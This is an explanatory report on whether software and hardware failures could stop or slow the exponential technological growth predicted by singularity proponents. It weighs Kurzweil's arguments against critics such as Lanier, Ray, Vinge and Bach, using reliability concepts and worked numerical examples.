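# The "glitch" objection to the singularity: can software and hardware failures slow exponential technological progress?

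## What the singularity claim says and what counts as a failure

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Writers disagree about when it will come and what will cause it, but most expect growth to feed on itself as better machines help produce better machines. Critics who raise the "glitch" objection argue that machines break more as they become more complex, so bugs and breakdowns will stop or at least slow this growth. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known defender of the prediction, has responded to the objection. Judging between the two sides requires defining what is supposed to grow and what counts as a machine failure.

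### The explosion and the trend

The idea of runaway machine improvement goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Good's better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design one better than itself, and the new machine could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

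In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted Good's definition and gave the event the name still used today. He was interested in prediction and described the singularity as the point past which "our models must be discarded". It requires greater-than-human intelligence. Without that, Vinge wrote, progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

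Vinge also described how the singularity might never happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, so computers would become very powerful but then stop improving. This scenario resembles the glitch objection because complexity outgrows the means of handling it in both, although nothing malfunctions in Vinge's scenario.

Whether a loop like Good's runs away depends largely on how many further improvements each improvement in intelligence triggers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction and says that each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.2, for example, one improvement leads to 1.2 in the next round, 1.44 in the round after that, and about 38 in the twentieth. If bugs ruin a tenth of the improvements in every round,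 the average drops to 1.08 and the twentieth round yields between four and five. If bugs ruin a fifth, the average is 0.96, every round is smaller than the one before, and the process dies out after about 25 improvements in all.

These figures are invented, but they show why failures could matter a great deal to a feedback loop. Near the threshold, where each improvement triggers about one more, a modest rise in the failure rate can determine whether growth explodes or dies out. The same rise would have little effect if each improvement triggered three more, because bugs would have to ruin two thirds of them to stop the growth.

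The effect of a breakdown also depends on the length of each round of improvement, because a lost week is a larger share of a short round than of a long one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, separates three loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, which is the time it takes to train a new model. Chip production has the longest, because it requires building new factories.

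Kurzweil's central claim, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), is that the capability and price-performance of information technology (the amount of computing a dollar buys) grow exponentially. He argued that when one technology exhausts its potential, another replaces it and the growth continues. As evidence, he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by his estimate it was doubling every year by 2001.

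A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the example of a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later they cover the whole lake, after passing through roughly 1.6, 3, 6, 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent.

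By the same arithmetic, a frost that kills half the pads sets growth back by exactly one doubling, or a few days. Anything that permanently lengthens the doubling time does much more harm, because the loss compounds. Kurzweil's own figures show the effect. *Questions and Answers*, a companion text to his 2005 book, put the doubling time of information technology at about a year, which makes a factor of a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty. *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which is a doubling roughly every sixteen months. Doubling every twelve months would have given a factor of about 260,000 over the same eighteen years or so. Growth was still enormous and exponential, but the four extra months per doubling reduced the total gain by a factor of more than twenty.

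Good and Kurzweil both describe feedback loops. Kurzweil explains his trend by the way each advance makes the next stage easier to design, and he expects machines to redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle. He dates the singularity to about 2045 and treats it as a metaphor, not as literally infinite growth. Good, however, argues from a mechanism, and his conclusion follows if the mechanism works, while Kurzweil extends a measured curve. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he allows this only for a steady exponential against ordinary calendar time, and only after checking that the technologies needed to sustain the growth are available and will not saturate. Taken strictly, the two claims conflict because, as Yudkowsky points out, extending today's curve smoothly past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines leaves out the speed-up those machines would cause.

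Failures therefore affect the two arguments differently. An extrapolation already reflects past failures, since engineers achieved a century of growth with machines that burned out and crashed. Kurzweil notes that the trend also ran smoothly through wars and depressions. A critic of the trend has to show that failures will become worse relative to the means of coping with them. The intelligence explosion has no century of data to support it, so a critic of Good's loop has to show that failures would keep each round from producing more than the last, or would make the rounds very long.

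### Faults, errors and failures

Everyday words for things going wrong are imprecise. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, distinguishes three stages. A fault is a defect, such as a mistake in a program. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes. A failure is the wrong service that a user then receives. "Bug" means a fault, while "breakdown" and "malfunction" mean failures. "Glitch" can mean any of the three, so this report uses it only to name the objection as a whole.

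A software bug from the 1991 Gulf War illustrates each of the stages. A Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 people. The battery's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the software had to convert this count to seconds, but a tenth has no exact value in binary arithmetic, just as a third has none in decimals. The fault was that the program cut the value short, by about a ten-millionth of a second for each tick of the clock.

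The timing error grew as the ticks accumulated. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives it as 0.0275 seconds after eight hours of running and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. According to *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the software used the time to place its "range gate", the part of the radar beam in which it looked for the target. At GAO's example speed of 3,750 miles an hour, a missile covers about 46 metres in 0.0275 seconds and about 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds.

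The failure was the missed interception. According to the summary in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery had by then run continuously for over 100 hours, and its tracking calculation had become less accurate the longer it ran. The same fault had already caused a small error after eight hours, which a restart would have removed by resetting the clock to zero.

Many errors never become failures, as Avižienis and colleagues stress. The system may never use the part of its memory that holds the wrong value, may overwrite the value before using it, or may have redundancy (spare or repeated parts) that keeps the service correct. Faults can also lie dormant until a particular input triggers them. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic changed the code its Claude models use to choose each piece of text. The change triggered a latent bug in a compiler, a program that translates code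 into instructions for a chip, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The bug affected requests to one of the models for almost two weeks, InfoQ (2025) reported.

In that case, the compiler failed to translate correctly, and its failure became a fault inside Anthropic's service. Avižienis and colleagues treat this as the general rule: when a component fails, the larger system that contains it acquires a fault, which may or may not cause that system to fail. What counts as a failure thus depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A dead chip has failed completely, but a data centre with spares can keep running without users noticing. Much of the dispute over the glitch objection comes from drawing this boundary differently, because critics tend to speak of machines and Kurzweil speaks of whole fields of technology.

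### Reliability and the time between failures

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Krishnan (2003), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, expresses it as the chance that a system survives the whole period from 0 to *t*. Calling the Patriot battery "reliable" or "unreliable" without stating a time would mean very little, because its clock error was more than twelve times as large after 100 hours as after eight.

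Mean time between failures is the average running time from one failure to the next. A machine that runs for 10,000 hours and fails four times has a mean time between failures of 2,500 hours. If failures occur at random, at a constant average rate, reliability over a time *t* equals *e*^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the mean time between failures and *e* is about 2.718. A machine with a mean of 1,000 hours has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a ten-hour job without failing and a 90 per cent chance of getting through a hundred-hour job. Its chance of lasting 1,000 hours is only 37 per cent, although 1,000 hours is its average. A longer job therefore needs a more reliable machine. The formula does not fit systems like the Patriot, whose failure was not random because the danger grew with every hour the system ran.

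Neither measure includes repair time, which can affect the speed of progress more than the number of failures does. A computer that fails once a day and recovers within a minute loses less than 0.1 per cent of its working time, while one that fails once a year and needs a month of repairs loses about 8 per cent. Engineers use a separate term, availability, for a system's readiness to give correct service.

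### Three questions in one word

Someone who says that glitches will spoil the singularity may mean that failures could prevent runaway growth, slow it, or make it dangerous. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The strongest claim is that failures prevent the singularity. For Good's loop, this means that failures hold the yield of each improvement at or below one. For Kurzweil's trend, it means that the curve flattens and no new technology revives it. Slowing requires only a lower yield that still exceeds one, longer rounds, or a longer doubling time. For example, Kurzweil forecasts a millionfold gain in twenty years, which takes twenty doublings, or one a year. If each doubling took sixteen months, the same gain would take almost twenty-seven years. A critic who had predicted a delay would then be right, but not one who had predicted that the gain would never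 come.

This report is about whether failures could prevent or slow technological growth, which is a separate question from whether the technology is dangerous. Engineers distinguish reliability from safety. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as the continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, and a system can have either without the other. A research computer that crashes every night and loses the day's results is unreliable but harmless, while a machine that never crashes could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aim. Good recognized this danger when he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Danger matters here only where an accident, or the fear of one, leads people to stop or delay the work. The Patriot's bug killed 28 people,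 but computers kept getting cheaper at the usual pace.

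## The case that failures will stop or slow the growth

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, made an early version of the objection in 1998. He contributed two paragraphs to a collection of comments on Vinge's singularity that the economist Robin Hanson put online. *Singularity* (Nielsen 1998), a reply posted to an online discussion, quotes both paragraphs in full. Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that "nothing works perfectly". He argued that if a small part of humanity began to race ahead of the rest, glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt it.

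The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where a quantity that becomes infinite at some point has a singularity there. A resistive term subtracts from growth, as friction subtracts from speed. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. It reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after nine tenths of a year, and infinity after one year. If a loss equal to half the quantity offsets some of this growth, the quantity still becomes infinite, but after about 1.4 years. A loss equal to a thousandth of the quantity's cube is much smaller at first, but it stops the growth at 1,000, where gain and loss are equal.

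Benford is therefore right that a suitable term can remove the infinity, but the resistance has to grow faster than whatever drives the growth. Weaker resistance may only delay the infinity. He gives no reason in his comment to think that resistance from glitches would grow fast enough. Nielsen, a physicist then at Caltech, made a similar complaint, suggesting that a superintelligence might get around the resistive terms and that interruptions might be temporary. He asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following once the interruptions had passed.

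### Software that breaks before it bends

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, gave a reason to expect that obstacles to progress will grow as the machines do. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he disagreed with colleagues who thought computers would overwhelm humanity in perhaps twenty years. He thought they had confused ideal computers with real ones. Real computers break for reasons engineers cannot always analyse, and they are hard to improve, largely because so much depends on old code that nobody can easily replace.

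Lanier accepted that hardware was improving exponentially. He described Moore's law as a doubling of chip speed for a given cost about every year and a half. But he said programmers did not write much better software as their computers got faster, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. He blamed this mainly on brittleness, the tendency of a small fault to cause a total failure. He argued that because software "breaks before it bends", it has to be perfect in an imperfect world.

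In a later essay, *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound), Lanier explained why this should hold back improvement as well as annoy users. Evolution can build on small genetic changes because they usually have little or no effect, but a small change to a program too often causes a crash, from which nobody learns anything. As programmers build new software on top of the old, the old parts become steadily harder to change.

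His favourite illustration was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took about an hour, but ten years later, on a much faster laptop, it had to run overnight. One reason was that the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them, so data had to queue. Another was that for many tasks the work grows faster than the amount of data.

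If computer speed doubles every eighteen months, computers become about 100 times faster in ten years. If a user's data also grows 100-fold in that time, a one-hour task whose work grows in proportion to the data will still take an hour. But if the work grows with the square of the data, the task will need 10,000 times as many steps and take 100 hours, or a little over four days.

Nothing malfunctions in this example, and the newer index presumably covered far more files, so the owner got something for the longer wait. The example is better evidence that hardware gains are lost than that machines break down. But Lanier also described a way that fast hardware can cause faults. Rapid improvement in processors pushes companies to revise their programs more often, and programmers who are short of time take shortcuts that make later changes harder. In that case the growth itself creates the resistance,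 as Benford's argument requires.

Lanier expected that if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years and software stayed mediocre, the result would be a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would be occupied with maintaining computers. A simple model gives the same result. Suppose that repairs take 10 per cent of a workforce's effort, that repair work doubles with each generation of machines, and that the workforce's capacity grows by only half. Repairs would take 13 per cent of the effort after one generation, 32 per cent after four and all of it after eight. If capacity also doubled each time, repairs would stay at 10 per cent.

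The argument depends on whether the difficulty is permanent. Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because of the nature of software. He called this the most important question about the future of mankind, if the singularity predictions have any credibility. He leaned towards the second explanation, though he described his evidence as metaphorical. In every system he knew of, the parts that could change quickly could not change much. A programmer in 2000 could write a small web program quickly, but it would look like all the others. For the same reason, he doubted that a learning program running on an old operating system would become clever enough to rewrite that system.

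### More power without more complexity

Computers have become enormously more powerful while remaining usable, but Thomas Ray, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma who worked on evolving computer programs, thought this was weaker support for the trend than it seems. His essay *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, in the collection *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), distinguishes computing power, the number of operations a machine performs each second, from computing performance, what the machine can do with them. Ray accepted that power would one day reach the level of the human brain. But chips became more powerful because manufacturers packed more components onto them, not because designs became exponentially more complex. A century of growth in power is therefore no evidence that engineers can handle a matching growth in complexity, which Ray thought intelligent software would require.

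Ray believed that engineers were already near their limit. He wrote that the most complex human creations were "showing alarming failure rates", and he listed satellites, orbiting telescopes, space shuttles, interplanetary probes, the Pentium chip and computer operating systems. The largest programs of the time, in operating systems and telephone networks, had tens of millions of lines of code, and he thought it unlikely that people could produce and manage software with hundreds of millions or billions.

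The list is weaker evidence than the forecast about code. Ray gives no failure rates for these machines, and no earlier figures to show that the rates were rising. Most of the items are also unusual, since engineers can't repair a probe on its way to another planet and have few chances to practise. Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that failure rates in critical systems are very low. The forecast is specific enough to test, and the later section on software bugs compares it with what programmers went on to build.

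### Vinge's logarithmic law

Vinge gave the most exact version of the objection, although he did not believe its conclusion. He had been writing about the singularity since 1983 and gave several talks on how it might fail to happen. At a USENIX computing conference in April 2005, he proposed a "counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he credited to Murphy, of Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will (Vinge, 2005). It holds that a software system's maximum effectiveness is proportional to the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness, meaning speed, bandwidth and memory.

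A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. The logarithm of 1,024 is 10, because ten doublings turn 1 into 1,024. If *H* is the power of the hardware, *S* the effectiveness of the software and *k* a constant, then *S* = *k* log₂ *H*. When hardware doubles every *T* years from a starting value *H*₀, this becomes *S* = *k* log₂ *H*₀ + *kt*/*T* after *t* years. This is the equation of a straight line, so each doubling of the hardware adds the same amount to the software's effectiveness. In the table, *k* is 1, and the hardware starts at 1,024 and doubles every year.

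| Year | Hardware power | Software effectiveness | Software gain over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 | |
| 10 | about 1 million | 20 | 100 per cent |
| 20 | about 1 billion | 30 | 50 per cent |
| 30 | about 1 trillion | 40 | 33 per cent |

Over thirty years, hardware improves by a factor of about a billion and software by a factor of four. The software never stops improving, but doubling its effectiveness requires squaring the power of the hardware. The first doubling takes ten years, the second twenty and the third forty. The factor of four depends on the starting point chosen here, but software effectiveness grows linearly over time from any starting point.

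The law slows a feedback loop less than it slows a trend. The table assumes that hardware doubles every year regardless of the software, but in Good's loop, better software speeds up the design of hardware. If the rate at which hardware doubles rises in proportion to the software's effectiveness, that effectiveness doubles about every seven years, reaching 20 after seven years and 40 after fourteen, and hardware grows faster than exponentially. The logarithmic law therefore prevents a runaway only if something also keeps better software from speeding up hardware that much.

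When Vinge (2005) repeated the law at another conference that September, he listed among the symptoms of failure software too weak to support radical hardware research and hardware demand that lagged behind Moore's law. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) combines these into an imagined future history called the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which programmers attempt projects that use the increasing power of hardware, and the projects fail so badly that their owners can only abandon them. Some failures are deadly. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system could bring a dozen aircraft to the same place at once, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide.

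Customers then stop paying for advanced hardware that nobody can properly use, and manufacturers slow their plans to improve it. Moore's law fails even if no physical barrier is in sight. Research into new materials also stagnates, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers. Vinge expected simple, repetitive hardware such as data storage to stagnate last, which would leave people with superb entertainment and very large databases that they lacked the software to exploit.

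This scenario goes further than the one in Vinge's 1993 essay, in which engineers could not automate the design of more complex chips. Here, failures hold back growth by making the next machine not worth buying. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the 2007 talk, billion-dollar software projects had already failed at the FBI, at the US tax authority and in air traffic control. Those cases show that large projects can fail, but the scenario depends on failures being common enough to deter buyers in general. Vinge offered no data for the logarithmic law and no way to measure "effectiveness".

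He also considered whether computing could end suddenly, and thought software was an unlikely cause. He argued in the USENIX talk that one bug should not bring down every program as long as people use many different programs for the same jobs. He worried more about semiconductors, because nearly everything depends on them and some of the parts are alike everywhere. Anything that disabled those parts would produce a correlated failure, in which many machines fail at once from the same cause.

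### Who debugs the debugger?

James Bach, a software tester, thought the singularity was an idea "conceived by people who aren't testers". In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, Bach (2007) predicted that the singularity would run into a "Complexity Barrier". Technology becomes more prone to breakdown as it becomes more complex, and he expected the energy and resources needed to get past the barrier to approach infinity.

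As part of his case, Bach argued that a program capable of taking over from humanity would contain bugs, and that only an even more masterful program could remove them. That program would also have bugs and need a still more masterful one to debug it. Because this series would never end, he concluded that the first program could never work.

The argument assumes that a program must be debugged by something more capable than itself, and that all its bugs must be fixed. The first assumption is doubtful, since people find faults in programs that far outperform them at particular tasks. A reader named Andrew, who worked as a tester and programmer at a large software company, challenged the second in the comments under Bach's post. He wrote that technology has always had bugs, and that engineers have always fixed enough of them for it to work. He added that the historical curve of progress already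 includes any slowdown bugs cause.

Bach answered that he was asking for sufficient testing, not perfection. He also denied that the curve meant anything, because nobody had shown how computing power turns into intelligence, so his other demand was for a "workable test plan for the Singularity". A tester needs to know what a product should do before judging whether it does it, and Bach saw no agreed definition of intelligence to test against. To show how little an existing measure might be worth, he answered "true" to every question on an online IQ test, as a one-line program could have done, and scored between 85 and 99.

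Bach conceded in the same discussion that tests do not affect whether the singularity happens. They affect whether anyone should believe the people who announce it, so the missing test plan is a reason for doubt but does not slow progress. But Bach also asks in his post why anyone should expect a narrow intelligence that redesigns itself to do a good job rather than a terrible one. Testing matters here, because a machine that cannot test its changes cannot tell improvements from damage.

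Suppose a machine proposes 100 changes to itself, half of which would make it 1 per cent better and half 1 per cent worse. With a perfect test, it keeps only the good changes and ends up 64 per cent better. With no test, it keeps them all and ends up slightly worse. With a test that passes every good change and catches four fifths of the bad ones, it still ends up 49 per cent better. In this invented example, having a decent test matters much more than making it perfect. Bach holds that nobody has a decent test for general intelligence.

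Andrew also disputed the claim that complexity causes breakdowns. He wrote that complexity adds ways to fail but need not raise the overall chance of failure, and that airliners had become both more complex and safer since the 1950s. Bach agreed that complexity alone need not make a machine unreliable. But he attributed safer flying to a huge investment, much of it in reducing complexity, for example by simplifying the pilots' work and continuing to fly old designs such as the Boeing 747. He compared complexity to an elephant that can grow until feeding it costs more than it is worth.

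That claim is easier to defend than a barrier of infinite cost, because it requires only that upkeep eventually exceed the benefit. It also resembles Lanier's planet of helpdesks. But Bach did not keep to this claim, and later in the discussion he wrote that complexity would "inevitably crush reliability".

### The argument in four premises

These writers differ in what they expect to fail, but most of what they say fits a single argument:

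1. More capable machines have to be more complex.
2. More complex machines fail more often, or fail at greater cost.
3. Failures use up time, money and effort that would otherwise produce progress.
4. No means of preventing, repairing or tolerating failures improves as fast as complexity grows.

It follows that failures take a growing share of each advance, and that growth slows and may eventually stop. This conclusion depends on the fourth premise. In the model of the repair workforce, the other three premises are true even when capacity keeps pace with the work, but repairs then take a constant tenth of the effort and growth continues.

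Kurzweil largely shares the premise about complexity, since he too describes systems that become increasingly complex. His main reply is that progress belongs to whole fields and not to particular products. This challenges the premise that failures slow progress, and the next section examines it. The section on the middle view covers how much failures slow progress. Living things and computer hardware are test cases for whether complexity has to bring more failures and whether the means of coping with them can keep up. The section on software bugs is mainly about the means of coping. The section on AI systems that do long tasks applies the last three premises to Good's loop, where an undetected error in one step can spoil the steps that follow.

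If the fourth premise holds permanently, and coping always lags behind complexity, the singularity will not come. Only Bach predicted this outright, writing that the singularity would be "drowned and defeated", though even he told one reader that he hoped for a gradual version in which reliability problems acted as a brake. If the lag ends, growth can resume, which is closer to Lanier's position. In *The Gory Antigora* he expected brittle software to have a "huge dampening effect" on any very fast takeoff, but only while it stayed brittle. He warned that the problem produces many promising partial results that turn out to be useless.

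Benford expected most of humanity to take no part and glitches to interrupt the few who pulled ahead, but he allowed that some might get through. Ray thought the question was open. He hoped that evolution inside computers might produce complexity that no engineer could design, though the programs evolved so far had contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information. Vinge described the Age of Failed Dreams, but said in the same talk that he still considered the singularity the most likely future, barring a catastrophe.

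## Kurzweil's reply that progress belongs to fields, not products

Kurzweil first replied to Lanier, in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), where he agreed that plenty of software is bad but denied that complex software has to be brittle. He replied to Ray four years later in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he addressed fourteen criticisms of his forecasts. Under the "criticism from failure rates", he quoted Ray's list of troubled machines and also named Lanier.

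Kurzweil directly addresses failure rates in only a few paragraphs. He asks which alarming rates Ray means, saying that critical systems almost never malfunction, and he attributes more of the alarming failures to human error than to the machines. He says the faults in Intel's chips did little harm. He also expects self-organising methods such as neural networks to keep complexity manageable, and he points out that human intelligence is imperfect too.

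Blaming human error helps Kurzweil's argument less than he suggests, because a project loses as much time when a tired operator wrecks a machine as when a part breaks.

Kurzweil makes the most general part of his reply elsewhere in the chapter, under the "criticism from incredulity", his name for plain disbelief. Some critics argue that nobody can forecast technology because futurists have often been wrong. Kurzweil concedes that it is very difficult, if not impossible, to predict which company, product or technical standard will succeed, but he holds that the overall capability of information technology follows a predictable exponential curve.

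Kurzweil wrote this about forecasting, but it extends easily to breakdowns, because a breakdown is one of the many accidents that determine whether a single project succeeds. On this reading, machines can fail often without their failures mattering much to the field.

### Engineer's pessimism

Kurzweil also tried to explain why a gifted engineer like Lanier would disagree with him. He borrowed the phrase "engineer's pessimism" from a colleague, Lucas Hendrich, to describe the outlook of people so absorbed in today's difficulties that they miss where their own field is going.

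His main example is the human genome. By his account, biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and doubted that it could be finished in fifteen years. At a constant speed, it would have taken 10,000 years. But if output doubles every year, the total after *n* years is 2ⁿ − 1 ten-thousandths, and the work ends during the fourteenth year. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 and declared the sequence complete thirteen years later, in 2003, although scientists did not read the last 8 per cent or so until 2022.

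The example is a good warning against judging exponential growth by one of its early years. It has less to do with glitches, because slow work rather than broken machines discouraged the biochemists. Kurzweil also chose the example already knowing how it had turned out. Engineers who doubted in 1970 that fusion power or supersonic travel would soon be commonplace were just as immersed in the difficulties of their work, and they were right.

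Kurzweil gave a more specific answer to Lanier's complaint that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier. He invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old machine. He attributed the delays mainly to users, who keep asking for more functions and so keep their software at the edge of what the hardware can do. He argued that faster hardware would soon remove the delays if users were willing to stop adding functions. This is a fair reply to Lanier's example of the overnight file index on his laptop, but it addresses only slowness and doesn't rule out software crashing more often as it gains functions.

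Kurzweil accepts that software improves more slowly than hardware. He estimated from forty years of writing software that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. He said that three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If that means 12 person-months of work instead of 144, productivity rose twelvefold, doubling about every seven years, which is close to his estimate.

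Kurzweil's six-year doubling would multiply productivity by 32 over thirty years. In the example of Vinge's logarithmic law, software effectiveness only quadruples over the same period, and each further doubling takes longer than the last. So Kurzweil and Vinge disagree about the shape of the curve as well as its steepness. Neither had much data, and Kurzweil's figure, which comes from his own teams, measures how much software people produce, not how well it works.

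He also cited speech recognition software as evidence. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words. In 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and was far more accurate. That is 10,000 times as many words per dollar in sixteen years. The gain is impressive, but it comes from Kurzweil's own speciality, pattern recognition. One product also cannot establish a trend for a field, as his argument about fields and products implies.

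### Molecules and projects

Kurzweil compares a field of technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but we can reliably predict properties of the whole gas using the laws of thermodynamics. He argues that the result of one project is likewise unpredictable, but the chaotic activities of many projects add up to a dependable trend.

The comparison works for a gas because the molecules are numerous and nearly independent. Some hit the container wall harder than average and others more softly, and the differences mostly cancel. The relative size of the remaining fluctuations is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of molecules. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so its fluctuations are around one part in a hundred billion. A field with 100 equal and independent projects would still fluctuate a tenth as much as a single project.

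Projects are not independent either. They buy chips from the same factories, build on the same software and borrow from the same investors. Suppose that the yearly progress of each project has a variance of *s*² (the square of its standard deviation, a measure of typical scatter) and that any two projects have a correlation of *c*. When *c* is 0 the projects have nothing in common, and when it is 1 they rise and fall together. The variance of the sum of *N* projects is then *N s*² for the projects themselves plus *N*(*N* − 1)*c s*² for the pairs. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

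*s*²(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*)

As *N* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. The table shows the typical scatter of a field's average progress, in percentage points a year, when each project has a scatter of 10 points.

| Correlation between projects | 1 project | 100 projects | 10,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
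| 0.5 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

If the correlation between projects is only 0.1, going from 100 projects to 10,000 hardly makes the field's progress any steadier. The remaining variation comes from causes that the projects share, so adding more projects cannot average it away. In late 2011, for example, floods hit Thailand, whose factories made around 40 per cent of the world's hard drives. World shipments fell by about 30 per cent within a quarter and prices jumped. The industry took many months to recover, though the long-run trend towards cheaper storage continued.

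In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a much darker view of human projects than Kurzweil, who sees steady progress with occasional hiccups. Aaronson sees "a few fragile and improbable victories" over malice, stupidity and greed, which now operate on a planetary scale. A planetary disaster would end every project at once, so success in some could not make up for failure in others. Ordinary glitches worry him less, though he jokes that he expects frequent outages and terrible customer service if the singularity ever comes.

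Averaging has another limit that matters more to the glitch objection. It removes scatter around a trend but doesn't change the trend. Thermodynamics, for example, can predict the pressure of a gas very precisely without implying that the pressure will rise. If growing complexity makes every project a little harder each year, their average progress declines, and having a million projects only makes the decline easier to measure.

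In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier noted that some of the forces working against progress are themselves exponential and can absorb an exponential gain. His example was India, where population growth took up the extra food from high-yield farming. He wrote that the hard part is working out when one process will outrun its surroundings.

The gas comparison is therefore a good answer to a list of broken machines like Ray's. Space probes and faulty chips are single products, and many more such failures would be compatible with a smooth trend. But the comparison does not answer the claim that the ability to cope with failures falls steadily further behind complexity, because that would affect every project at once.

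### One curve after another

Kurzweil argues that the trend itself should keep rising even though each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then very fast, then leveling off as its potential runs out. The field keeps growing, he says, by switching to a new technology with its own S-curve. By 2001 he counted five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relay computers, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

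Kurzweil's clearest example is the change from vacuum tubes to transistors. Engineers eventually could not make the tubes any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. Transistors work on a different principle and need no vacuum, so that limit did not apply to them. They also had a market in portable radios before they took over in computers. He adds that as a technology nears its limit, the pressure to find a successor increases.

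Successive S-curves do not automatically add up to an exponential. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and replaces it after ten years. Capability then grows tenfold per decade, or about 26 per cent a year, even though each technology stalls. If each replacement takes fifteen years, growth drops to about 17 per cent a year. If each ceiling is higher than the last by a fixed amount instead of a fixed multiple, the field grows linearly. Failures could slow the field's growth by delaying the next technology or making it too unreliable to sell.

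Four changeovers in a century are encouraging, but four is a small sample. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of another success, after *n* successes and no failures, as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 5/6 for four successes. The rule assumes that nothing else is known. That makes the estimate too high here, since people study computing because it kept succeeding. Engineers also know a good deal about the candidates for the next technology, which could move the estimate either way.

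The fifth changeover would be the most useful test, but it has been slow to come. In 2001 Kurzweil expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limit in ten to fifteen years, and he reported dozens of projects on three-dimensional computing, several with small working systems. In 2005 he noted that forecasters had first put the end of Moore's law at 2002 and that Intel now put it at 2022. In his 2024 sequel, he still places the physical limits of transistors in the future and expects new technologies to continue the trend after that. Engineers have begun to stack chips and memory cells in layers, but the layers still consist of transistors. The old technology lasted longer than he had expected, which helped the trend but leaves his claim about the next changeover untested. Kurzweil himself wrote that the curve could be extended only if such successors were available.

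### What the curve counts

The 2024 sequel updates the evidence without changing the argument. Kurzweil reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent, a factor of more than 30,000. He also graphs computing per dollar from 1939 to 2023. The graph plots only the best price-performance that anyone had achieved, so it doesn't show how the average project performed.

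This strengthens his case against isolated failures. A record advances if a single project succeeds, whereas every failed project lowers the average a little. If ten independent projects each have an even chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 1,024. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that a shared cause, such as the loss of a common supplier, would ruin every project, the chance of total failure is at least 5 per cent, no matter how many projects there are.

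A graph that records only successful products also leaves out the money lost on failed ones. A company can spend billions on a chip that never works without changing the graph. Price-performance does not measure reliability either. Two computers with the same price and speed share a point on the graph, even if one crashes every hour and the other once a year.

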